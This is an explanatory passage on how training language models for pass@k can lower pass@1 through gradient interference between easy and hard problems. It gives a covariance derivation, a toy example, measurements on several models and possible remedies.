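Training for k = 8 lowered pass@1 by 2.6 points on mathematics and 3.8 points on code. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, it greatly improved both pass@1 and pass@k. By the end of training, the model had solved 89% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 22% under ordinary training. Gemma2-9B showed the same pattern on all three tests.

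### How problems can interfere with each other

Training for pass@k can lower pass@1, even though the two objectives push the model in the same direction on any single problem. Barakat and colleagues show that the conflict comes from averaging over problems. Two problems interfere if a small update that improves performance on one worsens it on the other. Pass@1 training weights all problems equally, whereas pass@k training gives hard problems far more weight. If the hard problems interfere with the rest, this extra weight can make the average update lower pass@1.

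Let w be a problem's weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), and let J₁ and J_k be pass@1 and pass@k averaged over all problems. Let a be the dot product of the problem's own pass@1 gradient with ∇J₁. A negative a means that improving this problem tends to lower average pass@1. Then

∇J_k · ∇J₁ = (average of w) · ‖∇J₁‖² + cov(w, a)

The equation follows from the definition of covariance, because the average of a is ‖∇J₁‖². The first term on the right is never negative, so a small pass@k update lowers pass@1 only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than that term. For that to happen, the heavily weighted problems must be the ones whose improvement hurts the others. Hard problems alone do not cause a conflict, and if no problem has a negative a, there is none at any k.

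Their toy example has two problems that look almost identical to the model but have opposite right answers. The model starts out favouring one answer, so it solves the easy problem 86% of the time and the hard one 10%. At k = 10, the hard problem gets a weight of 3.88 and the easy one about 0.0000002, so the hard problem almost entirely determines the update. After one large step, average pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.95, but average pass@1 falls from 0.48 to 0.46. The example's formulas imply that success on the hard problem rises to about 21% and success on the easy one falls to about 72%. With ten attempts, the model still solves the easy problem almost every time, so the drop barely lowers its pass@10.

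### Interference in language models

Barakat and colleagues looked for this conflict in two reasoning models, using only very easy and very hard MATH problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, these were 464 problems with a success rate above 85% and 86 with a rate below 10%. The average of a was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, only 29 of the 656 problems were hard, but switching to pass@k weights still moved the average from +0.030 to −0.274. Leaving out the problems in between makes a conflict easier to find, and the researchers measured gradients only for the parameters of the last hidden layer.

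A full training run gives stronger evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 MATH problems, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and tested it on all 500 MATH-500 problems. The averages over five runs were:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
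| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

A negative cosine means the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points while pass@8 rose by less than 1.7, and the gradients began to conflict early in training, as the theory predicts. The experiment has no matching run trained for pass@1, so the training setup itself may have caused some of the decline in pass@1.

Interference can also occur between two easy problems. On HumanEval, 5.6% of problem pairs interfered for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and the strongest interference was between two problems that the model solved every time. Pass@k training gives such problems almost no weight, so it doesn't cause this interference, but it also doesn't protect either problem from other updates.

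The starting success rate may explain why pass@k training lowered pass@1 in this experiment but not in Chen and colleagues' tests. Barakat and colleagues' model already had a pass@1 of 70%, so it had more solved problems to lose than unsolved ones to gain. Most of Chen and colleagues' models started much lower. GapFT, which trains only on problems that the model failed but can solve within eight samples, also made many previously correct answers wrong.

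*POPE* (2026) tried pass@8 training to keep easy problems from interfering with progress on hard ones, but according to Barakat and colleagues, it did not stop the interference. They suggest limiting the largest weights or reducing the weight of problems that conflict with average pass@1, though they haven't tested either.

A simpler remedy is to change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. Its final pass@k was higher than that of a model trained with k = 1 throughout, at every k above 1 that they tested, and its pass@1 was no lower.
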